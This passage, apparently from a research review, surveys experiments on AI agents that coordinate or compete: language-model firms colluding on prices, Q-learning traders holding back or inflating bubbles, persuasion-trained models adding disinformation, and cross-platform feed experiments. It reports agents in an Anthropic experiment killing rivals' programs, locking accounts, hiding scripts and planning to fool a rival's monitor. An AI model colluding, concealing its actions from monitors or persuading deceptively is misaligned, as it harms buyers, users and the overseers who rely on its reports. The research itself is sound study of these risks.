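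A company might try to prevent coordination by forbidding it in an AI agent's instructions. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated markets where two language-model firms choose how much of each product to make. Firms in these markets usually coordinate by each concentrating on a different product. The paper reports 90 simulations per condition, half with two copies of the same model and half with models from two companies. Without any restriction, half of the runs ended in severe collusion, and a written prohibition brought no reliable improvement. A public set of rules, enforced by software that monitored the market and imposed penalties, cut the share of runs with severe collusion to 5.6 percent.

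Garra's results support the same conclusion. A warning lowered the DeepSeek agents' prices but left some above the competitive level. Subtracting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a third seller that set its prices at random lowered them further.

### Testing for punishment

Rival sellers may charge a high price out of habit, or they may defend it. The difference matters because a new seller could undercut a habitual price and keep the customers it wins. Tran and Yu designed a test to tell the two apart. They copy a running market, including the agents' notes and the random numbers the models will use, then force one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10 percent. Any difference between what its rival does next in the copy and in the original should come from the cut. In practice, identical copies of some commercial models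 gave different answers more than half the time, which adds noise to the comparison.

A separate check is to change the currency so that every amount is ten times larger. A seller responding to the market should then charge ten times as much. A seller that always adds 0.5 to its cost charges 1.50 when the cost is 1, just above the competitive price of 1.47. When the cost is 10, it charges 10.50, far below the competitive price of 14.73.

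Tran and Yu trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by rewarding it for profit. They trained versions with different partners, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table shows results from one training run per type of partner.

| Training partner | Δ with its copy | Response to a cut, as a share of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.10 | 0% |
| A seller that copies its last price | 0.96 | 0% |
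| A seller that keeps undercutting | 0.96 | 100% |

The last two pairs earned the same profits, so they can't be distinguished by profits alone. A model trained against a seller that copied its price learned that low prices eventually reduce its own profits, but it never learned to respond to a rival's price cut because its training partner never cut first. A model trained against an undercutter did learn to match cuts. Even then, only four of nine training runs produced sellers that made cheating unprofitable, and cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable.

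Tran and Yu tested nine language models on pricing without further training, and only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. In eight sessions with the setup from Fish and colleagues, it matched a forced price cut almost exactly, but its average Δ was only 0.27, and two of the eight sessions looked like a cartel. Most of the agents in these tests that wrote about price wars never fought one, which is consistent with the general finding that agents' stated reasoning is an unreliable sign of coordination.

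The high prices in these experiments are real, but the evidence is often not enough to call them collusion. Keppo and colleagues reply that buyers pay the higher price whatever its cause. That is true, but the cause affects whether a new seller with lower prices could bring the price down.

### Anthropic's agents

The pricing experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) used between three and eight agents that all paid the same wholesale price, each maximizing its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round the group had explicitly agreed on minimum prices, as an ordinary cartel would, though no person had proposed it.

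Without the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but the evidence is much weaker. Identical sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price under full competition, and Anthropic reports neither how high the prices were nor what happened after a forced price cut. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices without coordinating. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave a piece of work exactly the same name.

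Agents that share a scarce resource can fail badly when they all make the same choice. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. This resembles the notification contest described earlier.

The court records left open whether software conceals its behavior when nobody has told it to, but AI agents did so in another experiment. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same server and told each to rewrite a program there in a different programming language, but didn't tell them about one another. The agents soon took one another for saboteurs. They shut down rivals' programs, locked rivals' accounts and disguised their own code. Claude Opus 4.6 planned to make its server report the wrong language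 so that a rival's monitoring program would mistake the server for the rival's own. Opus 4.8 used an innocent-looking name to hide a script that killed rival programs.

Anthropic ran 120 such episodes per model. Most episodes with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 percent of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The server had no customers or prices, so the results are weak evidence of how often pricing agents would use concealment. But they do show that agents can adopt concealment on their own when it helps them finish a task.

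### Platforms, sellers and shopping agents

Parties that aren't rivals can also coordinate. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the same biases in shoppers' AI agents. The platform's and sellers' strategies complement each other and leave shoppers worse off, without any agreement between them.

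As an invented example, suppose an agent choosing a kettle favors products near the top of the page and products with confident descriptions. The platform experiments with the order and learns that it earns more by placing high-commission kettles first. Sellers experiment with wording and learn to make bolder claims. Say the agent initially picks one inferior kettle 10 percent of the time. Either tactic alone raises this to 20 percent, but both together raise it to 50 percent, because the agent reads the first description most carefully. A test the platform ran before the sellers changed their wording would show an increase of only 10 percentage points.

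Neither party has to punish the other, because each gains from the other's tactic. This makes the arrangement more stable than collusion on high prices, where each competitor is tempted to undercut the others. The arrangement also affects many people at once if their agents run on the same model and share its biases. A shopper could correct for a bias she knows about, but she may see only the agent's recommendation.

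### Trading programs that hold back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put Q-learning programs into a simulated financial market. The programs trade for speculators who learn what an asset is worth before others do. The market also includes *noise traders*, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and long-term investors, who trade without regard to the news. A market maker can't tell which traders are informed, so it sets the price from the total of all orders. Speculators profit from the gap between the asset's value and its price, but every order they place narrows that gap for all of them.

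Tran and Yu use a simpler version of this market in which the figures are easy to follow. Suppose the asset is worth $1 more than the market maker expected, and every unit ordered raises the price by $0.47. Ignoring noise, two speculators would do as follows:

| | Orders | Rise in price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.71 each | $0.67 | $0.24 each |
| Both hold back | 0.53 each | $0.50 | $0.27 each |
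| One cheats | 0.80 and 0.53 | $0.63 | $0.30 and $0.20 |

In Dou, Goldstein and Ji's experiments, the programs learned to limit their trading without communicating, for one of two reasons. The first applies when there is little noise. The programs can't see one another's orders, but they can infer from an unusually large price movement that one of them traded too much. The others then trade aggressively in the next round, which reduces that program's profit. Economists call this a *price-trigger strategy*.

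When there is a lot of noise, the programs avoid large orders because of a flaw in how they learn. Random orders push the price up or down, and this affects a speculator's profit more when its own order is large, so large orders produce the worst single results. After a few of these, the program's estimate for large orders drops and it stops placing them. An estimate that is too low can then stay wrong forever, because the program no longer sees how the order really performs, whereas one that is too high gets corrected as the program keeps placing the order. Goldstein calls price triggers "artificial intelligence" and this mechanism "artificial stupidity". At medium levels of noise, neither works well enough to keep profits high.

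Tran and Yu's experiments with forced deviations support the second mechanism better than the first. In a fairly noisy market, their Q-learning traders went 86 percent of the way from competitive to cartel trading, but they never reacted when a rival traded more, so cheating was profitable. Programs that ignored the future, so that punishment could not deter them, held back even more. With little noise, rivals did react, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. These results may differ from the original one because the markets differ. In an earlier version of their theory, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) find that price triggers work only where long-term investors play a large part in setting the price, and the market that Tran and Yu describe has no such investors.

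With either mechanism, prices reflect less of what the speculators know, and other traders find it harder to buy or sell without moving the price. This limits coordination by price triggers, because the speculators rely on prices to see what their rivals are doing, and successful coordination makes prices less informative.

### Leading trend followers into a bubble

The speculators in that market take advantage of news. In a later market, described in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), they also change what other investors do. This market includes trend followers, who buy after a price has risen and sell after it has fallen, and traders who know the asset's value but lack the money to correct the price fully. The speculators' programs react to past results and also plan, by predicting how an action now will change the market they face later.

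These programs learned to wait for a real change in an asset's value and then exaggerate the price movement. After good news, they bought heavily at the same time and pushed the price above the asset's new value. Trend followers saw the rise and bought too, which pushed the price higher. The programs then sold to the trend followers, and the price fell back. The same strategy works in reverse after bad news. As in the earlier experiments, the programs did not communicate and had no instructions to coordinate.

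A small invented example shows why this is difficult. A share trades at $100, and news makes it worth $102. Speculators A and B can each afford two lots. Every lot bought raises the price by $1 and every lot sold lowers it by $1, and all trades in a round take place at that round's final price. When the price has risen by at least $3 in a round, trend followers buy one lot in the next round for each dollar of the rise, up to five lots in all. Neither speculator can start the process alone. If both buy two lots in round 1, the price reaches $104, and what happens next depends on when they sell:

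| | Price in round 2 | Price in round 3 | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sell in round 3 | $108 | $105 | $2 | $2 |
| A sells in round 2, B in round 3 | $106 | $104 | $4 | $0 |
| Both sell in round 2 | $104 | $104 | $0 | $0 |

Each speculator is tempted to sell one round early, and if both do so, the profit disappears. Dou calls this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that suited everyone at the start no longer suits them once the bubble has formed. Punishment is also weak, because a cheater has little to lose if the bubble never grows large. The programs overcame both problems with what Dou calls compounded price triggers, which Goldstein describes as related to the simpler triggers but more complex. In the example, a price of $106 in round 2 instead of $108 would show that somebody had sold early.

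The followers lose far more than the speculators gain, so the speculators' profits would be a poor measure of the harm. If both speculators wait and the price then returns to $102, the followers have overpaid by $27 in total, while A and B have made $4 between them. Most of the rest goes to others who sold at the inflated prices.

This is the market experiment closest to several optimizers steering the same people. Each program profits by changing the behavior of a population it doesn't control, and the change is large only when several programs push at once. The trend followers resemble people who watch, share or buy whatever is already popular. Several systems promoting the same topic could make it look popular enough to draw in more people, then earn money from their attention before interest fades. Each system could use a public view count or list of trending topics to see how the others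 are behaving, as the programs use the price. This comparison is an inference, because the experiments cover only investors.

The programs converge on these bubbles only when the simulated investors follow trends strongly. Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over to real markets more reliably than experiments on people, because the programs can't distinguish a laboratory from a real exchange. That may be true of the programs, but the trend followers are also simulated. Real investors who had lost money in several such bubbles might stop following trends, and the programs would then have to find another way to profit.

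## Experiments with AI messages that compete to persuade

The programs in those markets steered people through prices, while AI systems that write advertisements, campaign messages or chat replies steer them with words. The owners of these systems can train them on records of which words persuaded people. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether such training makes a language model less honest. The title is the paper's term for competitive success gained by sacrificing safe and truthful behavior.

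### Training on an audience's choices

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, short speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

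GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, each with a short biography. The paper prints two as examples, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. For each item, the model being trained wrote two messages, and each character commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then used one of two training methods. *Rejection fine-tuning* trains the model only on the message most characters preferred. *Text feedback* also trains it to predict the characters' comments, which may teach it what they liked about a message.

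The trained models beat their untrained versions in 50.1 to 57.5 percent of contests. El and Zou had GPT-4o check all the test messages for problems, and the table shows the percentage it flagged.

| Problem | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in speeches | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
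| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist language in speeches | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, corresponds to an increase from 17 to 49 of Qwen's 1,024 posts. The number of Llama's posts containing disinformation fell from about 80 to 57, even though its posts also became more popular.

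Another headline figure, a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand from Llama. GPT-4o ran each check three times, and in two runs the trained and untrained models had the same rate, 2.54 percent. The whole rise comes from the other run. The abstract also combines results from different models, pairing Llama's 4.9 percent gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 percent increase in disinformation. Under the same training method, Qwen's vote gain was 2.4 points.

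"Disinformation" here means only a number or quantitative claim that GPT-4o flagged as absent from the source. One flagged post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article reported at least 78. This definition would include correct figures from elsewhere and exclude false statements without numbers. GPT-4o's verdicts matched human judgments in 88 of the 100 cases that El and Zou checked.

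They also repeated the training with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again became more popular. On average, populist language rose by 19 percent and misrepresentation by 18 percent, while disinformation in speeches didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The untrained models provide a rough measure of chance variation, since neither audience had influenced them. Untrained Qwen's disinformation rate in posts was 1.66 percent in the first set of tests and 2.70 percent in the second, so many of the smaller changes in the table could be chance. Qwen's rise under text feedback seems less likely to be chance, because the rate reached 4.79 percent with both audiences.

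To test whether real people also preferred the trained models' writing, El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of descriptions of 49 products, one written by the untrained Llama and the other by the version trained with text feedback. Participants chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, close to its 55.9 percent among simulated customers. This suggests that training on simulated customers' feedback can make a model's writing more appealing to real people, but it doesn't show that people reward deception. If 2.6 percent of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product, only about one of the 49 would have done so, and the preference must have come almost entirely from something else.

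### Rivalry or approval

El and Zou attribute the changes to competition, but their design can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of training on audience approval. The model learned only which of its own two messages in each training pair the audience preferred, and no opponent learned or responded. A monopolist comparing two versions of an advertisement would collect the same kind of data, and developers commonly train chat assistants on such comparisons.

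To isolate the effect of rivalry, an experiment would have to compare a model trained on ratings of single messages with one trained against a rival that is also retrained. A third model, trained on its own randomly chosen drafts, would show how much a model changes just from training on its own writing.

No independent replication of El and Zou's paper seems to have appeared. *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, welcomes the paper because research on AI agents learning from social interaction had mostly dealt with collusion. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company's rules blocked the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

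### What a single AI persuader can do

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three much larger experiments, with a total of 76,977 UK adults, that measured how far AI systems move real people's opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with one of 19 language models. Compared with a control group, people who talked to GPT-4o moved about 9 points toward its side, and people who talked to GPT-4.5 moved 10.5. Reading a single 200-word message moved people 6.1 points if GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 if GPT-4.5 did. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

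Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added only about 1.6 points, and personalizing its arguments added 0.4. Training aimed at persuasion could add more. In one method, the model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, a second model predicted how far each would shift the person's opinion, and the system sent the reply with the highest predicted shift. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that the open models achieved without it. Telling a model to give facts and evidence also added 2.3 points, compared with telling it only to be persuasive.

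The researchers checked 466,769 factual claims and found that the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, a co-author, told Scientific American that once a bot runs out of accurate evidence, it has to start "making up claims".

The UK experiments help answer the question that El and Zou left open, because their models had no rivals and selecting replies or instructions for persuasiveness was still enough to reduce accuracy. Competition could still make the problem worse, for example if a company that would prefer honest persuasion loses customers to a less scrupulous competitor, but neither study tests this.

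Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, compared with 6.9 for professional canvassers, 4.7 for ordinary recruits and about 13 for the AI systems. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

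Volume seems to explain much of the AI systems' advantage. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to a similar speed and length, they did no better than debaters who had practiced against them. The limit also reduced the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

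But more facts don't always make a model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave four models the same fact-based instructions used in the UK experiments. The instructions slightly increased the persuasive effect of three models but reduced GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

Most of the change in opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI systems nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. A system that talks to people every week might sustain its influence, but these experiments didn't test that.

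### When persuaders disagree

Each conversation in these experiments had only one persuader. The same is true of a voter study published in *Nature*, which randomly assigned each participant a chatbot promoting one side or the other, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved almost four points toward Trump after talking to a pro-Trump bot, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points toward Harris after a pro-Harris one. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were about ten points. If such effects simply add up, a voter who hears two equally persuasive bots from opposite sides should end up with her original preference.

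Direct evidence on that prediction is scarce. An experiment on conspiracy theories comes close, because some participants talked to an AI system on each side, one after the other. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued for or against the theory. It raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size was not statistically significant, so arguing for the truth gave the AI no clear advantage on average.

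People who had heard the case for the conspiracy then learned that the bot had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. Adding the two separate effects would have left their belief 1.5 points above its starting level. But the correction had advantages that a rival company's bot would lack. It came last, it responded to the specific false claims in the first conversation, and the researchers had told participants about the deception.

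Costello and colleagues also instructed the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against a conspiracy, but raised it by only 4.6 points when it argued for one. If opposing persuaders both had to follow such a rule, they would no longer be evenly matched, because the side with better evidence would have the advantage.

Researchers who study how people could supervise very capable AI systems have tested debates in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. In some sessions, one copy of GPT-4o argued for a factual claim about the disease and another argued against it. In others, a single copy argued for a randomly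 chosen side.

| | Two opposing advisers | One adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Correct after | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Changed answer, mainstream group | 24.1% | 38.3% |
| Changed answer, skeptical group | 28.2% | 34.8% |

People changed their answers less often with two advisers than with one, which fits with opposing arguments partly cancelling. Accuracy still rose by almost seven points, whereas complete cancellation would have left it unchanged. When a lone adviser argued for a false answer to someone who had started with the right one, that person switched about half the time. In the mainstream group, people went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 percent of sessions with one adviser and 8.6 percent of sessions with two.

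*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with Claude Opus 4.5 and little-known scientific topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while accuracy stayed near 50 percent with a single adviser. The debate group started below chance, so random guessing the second time would have raised its accuracy by almost nine points. Another group read a debate and then discussed it with two models from different companies, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which argued opposite sides. The discussion raised accuracy only from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which could easily be due to chance.

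These results offer some support for the theory, described earlier, that rivals with opposed biases can inform a person well. But the debates were unusually orderly, because both sides had equal space and appeared together, and participants were asked to find the right answer. The type of question also matters a great deal. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges' accuracy ranged from 29 to 72 percent depending on the story. Debates about facts also provide little evidence about tastes or political values, where there is no answer key for checking whether people have moved in the right direction.

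### Agreement and distrust

When several AI systems promote the same view, their effects seem to add up at least partly. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), participants discussed social issues with either one agent or several that shared a stance. The groups of agents created more social pressure and shifted opinions further than the single agent did. But the agents in each group appeared together, so the result may not apply to a feed, an advertisement and a chatbot that separately promote the same thing.

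An AI that appears to oppose a message can also help persuade people of it. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), one agent tried to persuade a participant while a second agent argued back. When the second agent gave in, participants tended to be persuaded too. One company could run both agents, and users would struggle to tell the staged opponent from a real one.

Contradictory advice might also make people distrust all the advisers, but the evidence on this is indirect. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each of 83 people one chatbot before they discussed a social issue with another person. People whose chatbot consistently opposed them trusted it less, but were more likely to change their opinion than those whose chatbot agreed with them or presented both sides. Costello and colleagues found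 that trust in generative AI rose after a single conversation with a bot that argued for or against a conspiracy theory, and rose more when the bot argued for it.

Warning people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may not help much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a chatbot promoted sponsored books, and 61 percent of participants chose one. Telling people about the promotion in advance and labeling the books "Sponsored" lowered the share only to 55.5 percent.

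### A direct test

An experiment on rival AI persuaders would need four groups: one that talks to persuader A, one that talks to persuader B, one that talks to both in random order, and one that talks to neither. The persuaders should reach participants through separate apps, as rivals usually do, and shouldn't have access to each other's conversations.

The competing messages should also differ in strength. If message A alone moves people up 10 points and message B alone moves them down 10, an average change of zero after both could mean either that the effects canceled or that participants stopped trusting both. If B moves them down only 4 points, simple addition would give a rise of 6 points, while complete distrust would give no change. Researchers would also need to measure how widely opinions spread, because an average of zero could result from half the participants moving up and half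 moving down.

Such a test is feasible. If individual changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 1,400 people per group, or 5,600 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point departure from simple addition. The UK experiments had far more participants than that.

A second stage could let the persuaders retrain after each round. In one version, both would talk to the same people, and in the other, each would have its own audience. If accuracy fell faster with a shared audience, rivalry itself would be contributing to the dishonesty that El and Zou observed.

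### Getting people to listen

Even a very persuasive chatbot has little effect if few people talk to it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a Yale study led by Zhongren Chen, compared chatbots with ordinary campaign methods. In its second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a 30-to-60-second campaign video. According to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy*, the researchers also examined how hard it is to get voters to engage with a chatbot.

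Newer models have overturned the first finding. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen and colleagues found that conversations with four AI models raised support for an immigration policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. At those rates, a chatbot would have to reach two-thirds as many people as the video to change as many minds, but reaching them is still a problem. A video can play before another clip without the viewer's cooperation, while a chatbot needs people willing to type replies for several minutes.

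Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this argument. Their participants were paid, and the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. They note that the amount of exposure usually varies far more than the persuasiveness of each message. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain says that participants in the *Nature* study had volunteered and knew they were in an experiment, and that the researchers didn't measure actual votes.

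The objection applies most to a campaign bot that has to find its own audience. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose assistants every week, and a shopping assistant that favors certain products doesn't need to persuade anyone to start a conversation. The book experiment is closer to that situation than to a political campaign.

Whether opposing persuaders can balance each other also depends on whether both reach the same people. The debate experiments showed every participant both sides, but in daily life people can close an app that contradicts them. Costello and colleagues' participants found the bot that argued for a conspiracy more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and Song and colleagues' participants trusted an opposing chatbot less. If people mostly keep using the assistants that agree with them, they will seldom hear the other side's arguments.

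## Field and natural experiments across social media platforms

In the persuasion experiments, researchers decided which AI systems each person talked to. On social media, people choose their own feeds many times a day, and can switch within seconds when one becomes less appealing. Researchers have studied this by observing where people go when an app becomes unavailable, and by changing what several apps show the same person.

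### Where people go when an app disappears

The best evidence that platforms compete for the same people's time comes from an antitrust case. The FTC accused Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, of monopolizing "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends. The FTC left TikTok and YouTube out of this market because it considered them entertainment. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in November 2025, and his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) sets out the evidence he relied on.

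John List, an economist who testified for Meta, tracked the phone use of 6,000 people for four weeks. For the next four, he paid a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, and paid the others a fixed weekly amount. The first group cut its use by about two-thirds.

YouTube gained more of the freed time than any other app. But people already used YouTube a lot, so List also divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of the person's phone time. If TikTok normally takes 10 percent of someone's phone time and also takes 10 percent of the freed time, the ratio is 1, and TikTok is not a special replacement. If it takes 27 percent of the freed time, the ratio is 2.7.

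| Replacement | Ratio when paid to cut Facebook | Ratio when paid to cut Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | |
| Facebook | | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

No other app had a ratio much above 1. These ratios show which apps replace one another, but they don't measure what share of the freed time people spent away from their phones. In Ichihashi and Kim's model of addictive platforms, that share affects whether competition between platforms harms users.

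Outages and bans test the same thing without volunteers, since they affect everybody at once.

| Event | Where the time went |
|---|---|
| YouTube goes down for 90 minutes, 2018 | Time on Facebook rises 7% |
| India bans TikTok, 2020 | After nine months, time on Facebook is up more than 60% and on Instagram 150% |
| Meta's apps go down for several hours, October 2021 | TikTok gains most, then YouTube |
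| TikTok goes offline in the US for about half a day, January 2025 | Time on Instagram rises 58% or 72%, and on Facebook 12% or 10%, depending on the measure |

List compared India with a weighted average of other countries whose earlier usage matched India's. In that average, time on Facebook did not change and time on Instagram rose only about 25 percent. Indians ended up spending about twice as long on Instagram as the comparison predicted. India is the only case long enough to show lasting habits, but Instagram added Reels, its own short-video feature, in the same year, which may explain some of the later growth.

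The evidence that people switch apps is stronger than the evidence on which app they switch to first. Boasberg writes that Facebook took the largest share of the time freed by TikTok's American shutdown, followed by Instagram. That ranking fits the percentages in the table only if Americans normally spend about five to seven times as long on Facebook as on Instagram, and Boasberg doesn't address the discrepancy in the opinion.

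### The FTC's reading

The FTC's main objection to the switching evidence was the *Cellophane fallacy*, named after an antitrust case about the packaging film. A monopolist raises its price until customers are on the verge of leaving, and at that price even poor substitutes look like close competitors. Facebook is free, so the equivalent of a higher price is lower quality, such as more advertising. *Economic Experiments Weaken FTC's Case Against Meta* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that took Meta's side, notes that the FTC's experts also used this argument against the evidence from TikTok's shutdown.

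Boasberg replied that advertising has too little effect on use to explain the switching. When Facebook removed all advertisements for a small group of users, those users spent only 7 percent more time on it. Meta had estimated in 2021 that having TikTok made people use Facebook 17 to 26 percent less. His argument is persuasive about advertising, but advertising is only one part of an app's quality.

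The FTC also argued that Meta operates in two markets, so its short videos might compete with TikTok while its posts from friends have no rival. Boasberg answered that people were already leaving Facebook and Instagram for TikTok before Meta had Reels. In its post-trial brief, the FTC (2025) maintained that competition for "marginal minutes" does not disprove a separate market for social networking.

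The FTC announced in January 2026 that it would appeal. It argues that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not when the case came to trial (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which supports the appeal, objects to the decisive weight he gave to Meta's experiments on how people divide their time. The FTC was still pressing the appeal in October (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

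The outcome of the appeal has little bearing on whether the apps overlap. The appeal is about whether they are close enough substitutes to keep each other from exploiting users, and two apps can compete for the same half hour without being that close. The FTC itself accepted that Meta's short videos might compete with TikTok and YouTube. The overlap also extends to advertisers, who largely moved to Meta while TikTok was offline, according to a study cited by ITIF.

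### Changing three feeds at once

Outages remove an app entirely, whereas rivals usually make smaller changes to what people see. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested such changes on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, around the American presidential election. Their 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each feed before it appeared. It sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so both groups had the same delay.

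Each treated participant got one of five rankers on all three sites. The main outcome was *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other.

| Ranker | What it did | Change in polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
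| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings toward the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change offsets roughly two and a half years of growth. The result was only just statistically significant, and the researchers tested ten main outcomes, which made a chance finding more likely. But polarization was the project's central target, and the estimates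 for all five rankers point in the same direction.

Trust in other people also rose slightly. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, while time on X rose by 19 seconds. Stray and colleagues don't know why X differed, but if its own ranker had already been maximizing time spent, an outside ranker with another goal should have lowered it. They conclude that a platform can't be assumed to have found the best available trade-off between its profits and the public good.

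Participants lost interest in two of the feeds and, because the sites overlap, may have spent some of that time on X instead. Or they may have liked the altered X feed better. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it changed all three feeds for every treated participant.

Changing several feeds together should have a larger effect than changing one. Suppose someone sees ten hostile posts a day on each of three sites. A ranker that halves the number on one site lowers the total from 30 to 25. If the person finds that site duller, spends more time on the other two and sees three more hostile posts there, the total rises to 28. The same ranker on all three sites would lower the total to 15, and switching among them would not undo the effect.

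To measure that difference, an experiment would need some groups with one altered feed and others with all three altered. Like this experiment, it would test cooperation more than rivalry. Here, a single research team set one goal for all three feeds, while the platforms' own rankers still chose most of the underlying posts.

### Results from single platforms

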